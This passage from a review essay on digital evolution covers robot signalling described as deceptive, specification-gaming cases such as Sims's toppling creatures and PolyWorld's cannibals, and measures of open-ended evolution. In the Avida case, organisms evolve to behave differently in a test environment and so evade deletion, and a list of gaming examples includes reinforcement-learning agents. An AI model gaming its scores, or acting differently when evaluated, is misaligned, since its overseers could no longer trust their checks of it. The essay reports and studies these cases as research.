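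Floreano and colleagues used the word "deceptive" before the journalists did, applying it in 2007 to lights that robots switched on far from the food. They thought this signalling had evolved to reduce competition. Duncan's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) followed their wording. Yong's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (2009) described the later experiment accurately but used "deceive" in its headline, although by then the researchers wrote of "suppressing" information. In her thesis, Mitri concluded that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" and were concealing information instead.

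The robots' simplicity doesn't settle whether they deceive, because biologists' definition of a deceptive signal requires no intention. Two connections are enough to make a robot turn its light off at food, and neither represents what another robot perceives or believes. The light comes on when the weighted sum of the robot's inputs is above zero. For example, the constant input might contribute 0.3 and the food sensor −0.8 when the robot is on food, with the other inputs contributing nothing. The sum is then 0.3 away from food, so the light is on, and −0.5 at the food, so the light is off.

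Whether the light misled receivers depends on the baseline. Mitri calls a signal deceptive if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals who get no signal. She calls it unreliable if it evolved because it leaves them worse off than individuals who get the original, unaltered cue. The robots' lights clearly fit the second description better. The best foragers were slightly attracted to blue light, so following it a little did no harm, though robots that ignored it did about equally well. The main evidence for deception is that colonies with lights performed worse than those without.

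Blythe and Scott-Phillips distinguish suppressing information, by staying dark near food, from being dishonest, by lighting up elsewhere. The robots did both, but only the first was clearly a product of selection. They had lit up everywhere from the start, and the main change was that they stopped doing so near the food. The light elsewhere may have persisted because it drew rivals away, which would make it deceptive, like a grazer's call on bare ground. It may also have been left over from the random start. Wischmann and colleagues found out what their robots' signals were for by blocking one color in one place at a time and measuring the effect on performance. Similarly, blocking one robot's light whenever it is away from the food could show whether the light improves that robot's score.

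## Case reports of agents exploiting the rules of their world

The Lausanne researchers could work out what their robots' lights did because they had planned comparisons, such as one with robots that could not see blue light. Researchers find many other surprises in simulated evolution by accident. A researcher builds a world to study one thing, the population evolves something else, and the researcher changes the program and starts again. The published paper usually describes only the final version of the program.

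Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected such stories from the researchers involved. They asked on the field's mailing lists, received 90 accounts and published 32, with the contributors as co-authors. In many of them, agents scored well or multiplied by exploiting a rule that the researcher had written for another purpose. This requires no more intention than a deceptive signal does, because selection follows the rules as written, even when the researcher meant something else.

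The cases fall into three groups, depending on whether the flaw was in the score, the simulated physics, or the rules for how agents treat one another. Lehman and colleagues have categories for bad scores and software bugs, but none for flawed social rules. The clearest social loophole comes from PolyWorld, a simulated world that is not in their collection.

### Badly chosen scores

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of blocks, whose bodies and neural networks evolved together. To get creatures that could walk, he scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some turned a somersault on the way down, which carried them further. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which falling converts into speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature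 collapse and settle before he started measuring. His later populations evolved to crawl, hobble and hop.

Peter Krcah had more trouble when he bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that never moved and scored well because its center of gravity was already high.

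Krcah then changed the score to measure how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it during the test. A motionless tower would now score almost nothing. Yet some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long pole with a few large blocks on top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so its height counted as a jump. A pole one meter long could score about a meter this way without jumping. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have closed this loophole, though that fix is much easier to see in hindsight.

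Similar exploits appeared when Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. They scored swimmers by how far the center of mass moved. Some populations evolved to give a single push and drift to a halt. Others started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved the center of mass without any swimming.

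Both tricks beat nearly all the random creatures of the early generations, so they spread quickly. The populations then often got stuck, because no small mutation led from one push to continuous swimming. Giving more weight to movement late in the test helped, but the problem still occurred fairly often. Taylor and Massey thought a careful enough score could presumably rule out every unwanted behavior, but writing one would defeat much of their purpose, since they had hoped to describe what they wanted in general terms and let evolution supply the details.

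A test can act as a score even in a world with endogenous fitness. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and to keep them from evolving to replicate faster at the same time. He had the system measure each new mutant in a separate test environment and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise.

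Ofria found that the organisms had evolved to behave differently in the test environment, where they appeared not to replicate. Making the test more like the ordinary world reduced the problem but did not end it. He eventually solved it by comparing organisms with their ancestors and deleting any that would have replicated faster.

The deletions removed programs that were fast in the test, while competition favored programs that were fast in the ordinary world. Together, these pressures selected for programs that ran slower in the test than outside it. Organisms could evolve this behavior without knowing that they were being tested, as long as they could detect some difference between the environments and mutations made their behavior depend on it.

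### Flaws in the simulated physics

Falling over, as Sims's tall creatures did, would also work in the real world. In other cases, the scoring rule was reasonable, but the creatures did something no real body could do.

Nick Cheney and colleagues bred soft robots, made of small cells, to move across the ground. A physics simulator moves time forward in steps and checks for collisions only at each step. Short steps are more accurate but take more computing. Cheney's simulator saved time by using longer steps for bodies with fewer cells, because it treated these as more stable. The exploit worked as follows:

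1. The population evolved bodies with only a few cells, so the simulator used long steps.
2. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision.
3. The simulator corrected this impossible position by pushing the cells upward.
4. The push cost the robot no energy. By sinking and being pushed out again and again, it vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

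The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set its steps. The same system also produced robots that moved more naturally, including some that crawled like inchworms and others that galloped a little like horses.

Sims had similar problems. His first simulator calculated movement step by step with a simple method that built up errors when parts moved fast. Some swimmers exploited these errors by quickly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers launched themselves into the air by knocking two of their own corners together. Taylor and Massey's creatures sometimes made movements too violent for the physics engine to calculate, and their parts flew off in all directions. Taylor and Massey came to treat this as a normal hazard and ended a creature's test if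 it triggered too many warnings in the physics engine.

### A loophole in the social rules

PolyWorld is a flat world in which food grows and organisms move under the control of evolved neural networks. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) describes the world's rules and the first populations that evolved there. An organism can eat, mate, fight, move, turn, narrow its field of view and brighten its face. Every action uses energy. Two organisms that touch produce a child if both try to mate, and an organism that loses a fight may die and turn into food. Once a population can sustain itself by mating, there is no score, and an organism's fitness is simply its success at surviving and reproducing.

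Several of Yaeger's early populations evolved into what he called "indolent cannibals". They hardly moved. They stayed beside their parents and children, and mated with, killed and ate one another. In *Polyworld Movies*, a later commentary on his recordings, Yaeger recalled that for a while he got no other kind of population, and that this began to worry him.

The cause was a rule that gave each newborn a good supply of energy without taking any from its parents. Suppose a newborn arrives with 50 units, and its parents use 10 units in mating and then killing it. If they eat the body, they gain 40 units overall. Yaeger changed the rule so that each parent had to give the child a share of its own energy, set by the parent's genes. In the same example, the parents now give 50 units, use 10, and get back at most 50, so they lose at least 10 units by mating and then eating their young.

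After this change, the behavior became rare. Yaeger's 1994 paper reports that it recurred occasionally near the corners of the world, where organisms that steered badly tended to collect. In *Polyworld Movies*, he wrote that he still saw clusters, some of which moved as swarms, but never again saw the static cannibal colonies.

Yaeger concluded that the colonies' main advantage was a constant supply of mates, because the same colonies still evolved when he changed the rules so that dead organisms left no food. Eating their young, the cannibalism that gave these populations their name, was probably a secondary benefit. The supply of mates may have been enough because organisms received free energy at birth. If each newborn arrives well fed and can soon mate with its neighbors, a family line can keep going for a long time without finding much food.

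Tierra's parasites also depended on a permissive rule, since Ray let organisms run their neighbors' code. Ray presented the parasites as a discovery, but Yaeger treated the cannibals as a sign that something was wrong. When a simulation has no score, its organisms have no stated goal to subvert, so whether a behavior counts as an exploit depends on what the builder hoped to see. PolyWorld's more useful lesson about social behavior is how much depended on a single rule about energy. Under the same selection for survival and mating, the same kind of organism stopped forming these colonies when parents had to supply their children's energy.

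An unplanned feature of the rules can also protect cooperation. In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, organisms in a world called Aevol could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbors. The researchers first made secretion only a small burden on the organism, so that it evolved, and then increased the burden. Most populations soon stopped secreting. A few kept secreting, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population.

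Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, examined their genomes and found that the genes for secretion often shared a stretch of simulated DNA with genes for metabolism. As a result, most mutations that would have produced a cheater also damaged its metabolism. Helping still reduced an organism's fitness, but mutation seldom produced a healthy cheater. The reverse happened with André and Nolfi's foraging robots, among which mutation almost never produced an efficient reciprocator.

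### How much weight the stories can bear

These reports are good evidence because the people who tell them usually ran the experiments themselves and could inspect the programs, replay the runs and change the rules. When a fix removes a behavior, as in PolyWorld, that is reasonable evidence about its cause. A single clear case is enough to show that a certain kind of exploit can evolve.

The stories are much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, then picked the best third. Nobody counted the runs in which a population did what its designer wanted or did nothing interesting, so the 90 stories could have come from a thousand runs or ten million. Lehman and colleagues still conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and suggest surveying researchers to measure how common. DeepMind (2020), which calls such behavior "specification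 gaming", collected around 60 examples, including some from agents trained by reinforcement learning, but its list doesn't provide a rate either.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers usually fix an exploit and leave it out of the paper. Many cases have probably gone unreported. For example, Lehman and colleagues connect Ofria's story with the research behind *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), but that paper's abstract doesn't mention it. The best hints about how often exploits occur come from people who describe a whole project. Taylor and Massey repeatedly ran into exploits while using several different scores, and Yaeger's early populations were all cannibals for a time. But even Yaeger's paper describes behavior only from runs in which a population learned to sustain itself.

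Details can also change in the retelling. Ofria told the Avida story to Discover (2005) 13 years before the collection appeared. In both versions, the organisms evolved to respond to the test, but the versions differ on what they stopped doing there. Since both come from Ofria, the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Yaeger's two accounts differ in emphasis. *Polyworld Movies* gives more weight to children as a source of energy, while the paper reports the control experiment that pointed to mates.

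The collection's story about the Lausanne robots is a more serious example. In it, some competing robots evolved to signal at the poison, while others kept lighting up at the food but hid the light by driving behind the food. Mitri and Keller ran those experiments and co-authored the collection, but their published measurements show that the robots mainly stopped lighting up near the food and did not single out the poison. A few robots may well have done what the story describes, but it is a poor guide to what the populations did.

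Outsiders can check some of these cases. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, links to a film of "bloopers" in which his creatures cheat, and Lehman and colleagues link to a recording of Krcah's toppling poles. The code for PolyWorld and for the Digital Evolution Laboratory's *Avida* is public. Anyone could therefore run PolyWorld again with births that take no energy from the parents and count how many populations turn into cannibals. Yaeger warned that many of his early runs would be hard to reproduce exactly because he kept changing the program, but a count would not require an exact copy.

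Researchers noticed most of these exploits because something looked absurd, such as a creature that jumped ten times too high. An exploit that looks like the intended behavior may never come to light. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune nearly missed one when they evolved neural networks to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks chose almost perfectly, but they had hardly any connections and used little of the input from their sensors. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last been right. When they randomized the order, the trick stopped working. If the networks had been larger and more tangled, the researchers could have mistaken their high scores for evidence that they had learned to recognize poison.

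## Measuring whether evolution has stalled

A simulated population can keep changing after it has stopped adapting, because mutation continues to produce new genotypes (complete sets of genes). Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new adaptive forms without settling into a fixed state or a cycle. To test for this, they have to distinguish useful novelties from random ones.

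Bedau, Snyder and Packard proposed the best-known test in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998). They reasoned that useful innovations persist while useless ones usually disappear soon, so the ages of a population's innovations are evidence of adaptation. They called this evidence evolutionary activity.

### Counting what persists

The researcher first chooses a type of component to track, such as genes, whole genotypes or families of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one in every time step in which the component exists. A component that dies out no longer counts. Bedau and colleagues used the counters to define three statistics:

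- Diversity, *D*, is the number of components present.
- Mean cumulative activity is the sum of all the counters divided by *D*, or the average age of the components.
- New activity is the sum of only those counters that fall within a certain window, divided by *D*. The window starts at about the age where survival begins to look like the work of selection instead of luck, so it picks out components that have only recently proved themselves.

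Suppose four genotypes, W to Z, appear in a small pasture of grazers over six time steps, and the window runs from 3 to 5:

| | Steps when present | Counter at step 2 | Counter at step 4 | Counter at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1–6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| X | 1–2 | 2 | – | – |
| Y | 3–6 | – | 2 | 4 |
| Z | 6 | – | – | 1 |
| Diversity | | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean activity | | 2 | 3 | 3.7 |
| New activity | | 0 | 2 | 1.3 |

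At step 6 the counters add up to 11, so mean activity is 11 divided by 3, or about 3.7. New activity is 4 divided by 3, because only Y is in the window. W has already passed through it, and Z is too young. If these three genotypes lived forever and no others appeared, mean activity would keep rising, but new activity would be zero from step 11 on. Rising mean activity is therefore not enough to show that evolution is continuing.

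### The neutral shadow

Some components last a long time by luck. To find out how long, Bedau and colleagues ran a second population alongside the real one, called the neutral shadow. Whenever an agent is born in the real population, a random member of the shadow reproduces, with the same mutation rate. Whenever a real agent dies, a random member of the shadow dies. The shadow's members do nothing else, so no genotype in it can last because of an advantage.

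If the pasture's shadow contains four genotypes at step 6, with counters of 2, 2, 1 and 1, its mean activity is 1.5. Subtracting this from the pasture's 3.7 leaves 2.2, the part not due to luck.

The shadow also sets the window. Low counter values are more common in the shadow and high ones in the real population, and the window surrounds the value that is equally common in both. In one run of Holland's Echo, that value was 210,000 time steps, and the window ran from 170,000 to 250,000.

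### Echo and the fossil record

John Holland designed Echo to show how natural selection could build complex structures. Its resources are letters, and each agent's chromosome is a string of them. An agent can copy itself once it has collected enough letters to build another chromosome. Fitness arises within the simulation and depends heavily on how agents interact.

Each agent has visible tags and hidden conditions. When two agents meet, the match between one's conditions and the other's tags determines what happens:

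- In combat, the tags determine each side's chance of winning. The loser may get a chance to flee. Otherwise it dies and the winner takes its resources.
- In trade, each agent gives the other whatever it has left over of its trading resource, beyond what it needs to reproduce.
- In mating, which requires a match in both directions, the two agents swap parts of their chromosomes.

Bedau and colleagues tracked genotypes in Echo while varying the mutation rate, the chance of interaction and a "metabolic tax" that drained the agents' resources. They also applied the statistics to two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. They sorted the results into three classes:

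| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All shadows, and Echo with extreme mutation rates or with very little interaction and tax |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation, frequent interaction and a substantial tax |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

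In class 3, the total of all the counters grows without limit because the number of components keeps growing. A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. One that grew forever, but only with the square root of time, would count as bounded.

Echo never reached class 3. The statistics count only genotypes, so they don't show whether Echo's agents mostly fought or traded. In *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, Smith and Bedau (2000) concluded from other runs that Echo also lacked the variety of hierarchically organized groups that Holland associated with complex systems.

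The contrast with the fossil record is real but hard to interpret. Fossils have no shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils had adaptive value. The missing shadow is a limited problem, because classes 2 and 3 differ in diversity, which can be measured without one. But the growth in fossil diversity may have other causes, since Bedau and colleagues acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones.

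Standish (2000), in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, added that the supercontinent Pangaea broke up during this period. If the number of species on a continent is proportional to its area to the power 0.3, six separate continents should hold about 3.5 times (6^0.7) as many species as one continent with the same total area. By his rough estimate, the breakup accounts for a significant part of the growth in diversity since the Permian period.

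Echo's diversity could hardly have grown forever, since these runs took place at a single site with a fixed supply of resources. Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, pointed out that the Earth has a ceiling too, if only because it has a finite number of molecules. However, most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth goes unused, whereas artificial worlds typically fill up until they use all their energy. Comparing artificial worlds with the Earth may therefore mean comparing full worlds with one that is still filling.

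### Geb passes the test

Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial world was in class 3, and said that building one was among the field's highest priorities. Channon (2001) reported in *Passing the ALife test* that his own world, Geb, was in class 3.

Geb is a grid of 400 squares, each with room for one agent. Agents can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of them or mate with it. There is no food, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and other agents do. Each agent's neural network takes the outputs of nearby agents' networks as its inputs.

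*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) reports that in every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Its members used one another's outputs to keep themselves moving. They mated with a victim just before killing it, and the offspring usually appeared on the victim's far side, out of the killer's path. Then "rebels" evolved, which turned to face the circling agents and attacked them. Later agents were too complicated for Channon to analyze, so he relied on the statistics to tell whether evolution was continuing.

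His components were parts of the genetic rules by which each agent's network grows, and he counted only rules that the agent used. He had limited network size and the number of agents, so the diversity of components could not grow forever. Instead, mean activity kept rising while new activity stayed positive. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in a footnote, saying they had never observed it. Geb therefore passed differently from the fossil record, where families became more numerous but not older on average.

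Channon then found two flaws in the test. First, a single component that never dies out can make the mean rise forever. If one of ten components never dies out, that one adds a tenth of a point to the mean at every step. The median, which is the age of the middle component, avoids this problem, but in 2001 Geb's median appeared to level off after he subtracted the shadow's. Second, a shadow that has evolved at random for millions of steps no longer resembles the population it is supposed to match. Channon thought this made both the good and the bad results untrustworthy, and called the first test inconclusive.

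In the revised test, he reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A component's counter went up if the component survived in the real population but not in the shadow, and down in the opposite case. Geb passed again, this time with a rising median. Five of the 20 runs were exceptions because the population almost died out or stopped reproducing.

*A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) describes Stout and Spector's 2005 attempt to get a false positive from the revised test. They tried populations that changed only by drift, fixed fitness scores, and scores that changed at regular intervals, but none passed. This is good evidence that the test is hard to pass by accident. By 2024, Geb was still the only self-contained artificial world to have passed it.

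### Toy models that pass without being interesting

Maley built the simplest models he could that might pass the original test. In his "Urmodels", species with 32-bit genotypes spread over a grid of 65,536 niches. In the first, each species copies itself into empty neighboring niches, flipping one bit each time. Diversity grows quickly, but the ages of the genotypes are the same as in the shadow because there is no selection. The second gives an advantage to species that differ from their neighbors, but new activity seems to decline toward zero.

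In Urmodel 3, the species are parasites, and each niche contains a host with its own fixed string of bits. A parasite can displace a neighbor if it matches the host's string at least as well, and it occasionally spreads to a host that has never had one. Diversity and mean activity grew, and new activity stayed positive. Urmodel 4 lets the hosts evolve too. Maley concluded that both models had unbounded activity, but wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with Urmodel 3 as an example of open-ended evolution. He had supplied its niches in advance, and nothing the model produced could surprise anyone.

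Channon rejected the claim that these models pass the test, because Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow and Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow. Maley had also stopped both models before their grids filled up. Channon is right about the formal test, since subtracting the shadow's value leaves nothing in either case. Maley had acknowledged the problem with Urmodel 3, but expected its new activity to overtake the shadow's if the model kept growing. He also defended stopping early, arguing that life on Earth may still be in its growth phase too.

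Urmodel 4 shows a more serious weakness in the statistics. When hosts and parasites keep adapting to each other, a successful genotype soon becomes obsolete because the other side adapts to it. Selection then shortens the lives of genotypes, and the counters can record less activity than in a population without selection. An arms race like the ones among Tierra's parasites could therefore be mistaken for stagnation.

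The count can also keep rising when nothing new is evolving, because components that selection merely preserves still add to it. Maley suggested counting young components that multiply unusually fast. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolving patterns in a simulated continuous medium, uses a related measure that increases a component's activity only when its share of the population is growing, so periods without change add nothing.

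### What counts as a component

The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a component. In the grazer world, treating every distinct sharing rate as a component would give many components, most of them short-lived. Rounding the rates to the nearest tenth would give only eleven possible components, which could last much longer. The grazers would behave the same way, but diversity could never exceed eleven.

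Bedau and colleagues acknowledged that a world could fall into different classes at different levels, such as genes and bodies, and that a fixed list of components leaves out kinds of things that don't exist yet. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) reports a stronger version of this second objection from Stepney and Hickinbotham, who argue that truly open-ended evolution will move outside any measure defined beforehand. Bedau and colleagues partly answered the fixed-list problem by noting that big changes usually leave traces at other levels. For example, a count of cell types would have jumped when multicellular life began. They saw no such traces in Echo.

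These choices can change a test's result. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, studied a world in which agents clone themselves and eat one another. They used inherited values, such as a speed of 3, as components. Judging the curves by eye, they found that total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs, leveled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. Once they subtracted a regularly reset shadow, no run passed, and new activity was almost always zero. They suggest that tracking individuals or species instead might give a different answer.

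### MODES: several measures instead of one verdict

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2018), some of whom helped develop Avida, argued in *The MODES Toolbox* that classifying worlds as either open-ended or not had mostly been unproductive. They proposed measuring several signs of open-endedness separately, so that researchers could see which ones a change in the rules affects.

Their method replaces the shadow with a persistence filter. The researcher takes a snapshot of the population, waits a set number of generations and keeps only the genomes that still have living descendants. The next step is to reduce these genomes to the parts that matter, for example by replacing each instruction with one that does nothing and checking whether fitness changes. Four measures then describe what is left:

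- Change is the number of genomes that were not in the previous snapshot.
- Novelty is the number that have never appeared in any earlier snapshot.
- Complexity is the largest number of useful instructions in any one genome.
- Ecology measures how many types coexist and how evenly, using Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each type's share. Two equally common types give 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives only 0.06.

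Measuring novelty separately from change is useful when social behavior moves in cycles, as it does in many game models. Suppose a population consists of Tit for Tat players in one snapshot, unconditional cooperators in the next, then defectors, then Tit for Tat players again. Change is 1 in each of the last three snapshots, but novelty drops to 0 when Tit for Tat returns.

Dolson and colleagues found this pattern in a simple model with 20-bit genomes. When similar genomes had to share their fitness, change stayed high, but novelty died away as the population cycled through genomes it had already produced. Complexity in this model rose until it reached its maximum of 20.

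In Avida, novelty slowly declined, probably because useful mutations became harder to find. But complexity kept rising when organisms could earn processor time by doing logic tasks. Without those tasks, complexity rose, fell and then leveled off, because selection favored shorter programs that copied themselves faster. So whether Avida is stalling depends on the measure used and on what organisms can gain by becoming more complex.

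Measuring complexity separately also guards against mistaking size for complexity. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (Standish, 2002) found no increase in complexity in a run of Tierra that gave small programs no advantage, although the programs had grown longer.

Channon objects that persistence is not the same as adaptation, so the filter cannot replace a shadow. This seems right, since some lineages always survive, even when selection is random. Dolson and colleagues accept that some drift gets through the filter but see this mostly as an advantage, because drift can be an important part of evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) objects that some of the measures make sense only in Avida, though Dolson and colleagues had also applied all four measures to their 20-bit genomes.

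### Does every artificial world stagnate?

Most of the artificial worlds researchers have tested level off on these measures. Standish's Ecolab, a mathematical model of an evolving ecosystem, moved between classes as he changed the mutation rate, but its diversity stayed bounded throughout. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still describes complexity plateaus as the usual outcome.

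However, not every artificial world has stagnated when tested. Geb passes the strictest version of the activity test, and Dolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which fitness in Avida kept rising indefinitely. Researchers have tested only a small share of the worlds they have built, often with small populations, and a curve that looks flat after a few million steps may rise again later. They also disagree about what they are testing for, and *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) reports that open-endedness still has no rigorous definition.

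A population can also stagnate on these measures without failing socially. One that evolved stable cooperation and then stopped changing would fail every test, while the only world to pass the strictest test began with agents that mated with their neighbors and then killed them.

The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that no self-contained artificial world has come close to the complexity of living things. Geb passed the activity test, but Channon found that the number of active genes in its most complex agents grows only with the logarithm of the world's size, so each doubling of the grid's width adds about two genes. If the trend continued, a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would produce agents with about 53 active genes, whereas a nematode worm has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

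## Experiments on why complexity stops growing

If a limit keeps complexity from growing in an artificial world, removing that limit should let complexity grow again. Researchers have tried this by rewarding simpler abilities, enlarging the world, allowing agents to alter it, and removing the limit on how many forms can exist. These experiments have identified several obstacles, but a population that gets past one can still get stuck at the next.

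### Missing intermediate steps

A complex ability may fail to evolve because its parts are useless until they are all in place, as happened with reciprocity among André and Nolfi's robots. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this explanation in Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used the same nine logic functions as the later parasite experiment, but gave larger rewards for harder ones. Performing a function that needs at least *n* NAND operations multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2*ⁿ*, so NOT doubled it and EQU, the hardest, multiplied it by 32.

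The researchers then withheld some of the rewards:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in at least one population for each combination, so no particular simpler function was necessary. The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the populations that could earn every reward.

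Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful lineage step by step. EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions. The function depended on 35 of those instructions, 22 of which were also necessary for simpler functions, so a single mutation could complete a function whose parts had mostly evolved for other uses. Some mutations along the way were very harmful. The one just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation.

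Because only the rewards differed between treatments, the result is strong evidence that missing steps can block a complex ability. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that rewarding simpler functions had "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good answer about how complex features evolve, but it doesn't explain where new steps would keep coming from. The researchers wrote the list of nine functions, and once an organism can perform them all, there is no reward for a harder one.

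### Selection that stops at "good enough"

Complexity may also stop growing because a simple behavior already works well. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, looked for this in PolyWorld. They ran ten worlds normally, then repeated each with selection switched off, as in a neutral shadow, and called the repeats "passive" runs.

Instead of counting how long genes persisted, they measured the complexity of the activity in each agent's neural network:

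*C* = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*xᵢ* | *X* − *xᵢ*)

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the state of the whole network. Each term in the sum is the uncertainty about one neuron given the states of all the others. Three on/off neurons that act independently have a complexity of 3 − 3 = 0 bits. If all three are always in the same state, the complexity is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If two act independently and the third is on exactly when they differ, it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The measure is therefore high when neurons are coordinated but have different roles.

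During the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity rose faster in runs with selection than in passive runs, which had none. It then leveled off in the runs with selection but kept drifting upward in the passive runs, which overtook them at about step 7,000 and finished higher (0.33 against 0.275). So selection first pushed complexity up and then held it steady.

*How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) connected the timing to the agents' behavior. Food grew in two patches at opposite ends of the world, with 80% of it in one patch. By step 4,000 most agents lived on the patches, in roughly the same proportions as the food, and this distribution changed little after step 7,000. An agent could do well by staying on a patch and trying to eat and mate often. Most mutations would have made an agent worse at this, so selection removed them.

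Two other explanations seem unlikely. Large networks used no extra energy in these runs, because Yaeger had removed the energy penalty for size. The genes could also have produced more complex networks, since complexity rose to about 0.9 when he bred agents for complexity itself. Those agents mostly turned in tight circles and ignored food. Their behavior later became more varied, but they still did not look for food.

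In three of the ten normal runs, the plateau ended when complexity jumped again after step 20,000, apparently because a better strategy had spread. Yaeger and colleagues expected a more demanding world to push complexity higher, but this experiment did not vary the world. Their result also concerns one species in one simple setting. Miconi (2008) argued in *Evolution and Complexity* that the growth of complexity in evolution as a whole is best understood as a passive trend. Both could be right, since selection may push different species in different directions.

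### Small worlds and poor senses

Most of the worlds described so far held a few hundred or a few thousand agents. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran populations of more than 60,000, each agent with its own neural network. The agents have no score and do not learn during life. They need water, energy and "biomass", which they use to make offspring. Each offspring inherits its parent's network with small random changes.

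In a world called Beach, with sea on one side and land on the other, agents that wandered ashore often died of thirst before they found their way back. Their bodies left biomass on the land, so the sea gradually ran short of it and the population shrank. An agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water would have plenty of food. Bejjani and colleagues called this behavior "mining" and counted it as having evolved when the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They varied the size of the world and whether agents had a compass, with four runs of up to two million steps for each combination:

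| Width of the square grid | Agents at the start | Mining evolved, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mining evolved, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

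Because four runs is a small sample, the researchers added many more at two of the sizes. In worlds 512 squares wide, mining arose at about six times the rate it did in worlds 128 squares wide, and populations died out at about one twenty-fifth the rate. Having a compass had an even larger effect on mining, raising its rate about 35-fold.

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether large worlds do better only because each amounts to many small worlds running at once. They compared four worlds 512 squares wide with 16 worlds 256 squares wide and 64 worlds 128 squares wide, so that total area and the total number of starting agents were equal. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle ones, but it was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out. The number of agents at the start did not matter by itself. In a world 256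 squares wide, populations that began with anywhere from 128 to 8,192 agents soon reached similar sizes because the available resources limited them.

Larger populations produce more mutations, and a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, which leaves time for alternatives to evolve. In an interview in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), Aaron Walsman, who led the study, gave a simpler reason, that a large population is less likely to die out because of something that goes wrong early on.

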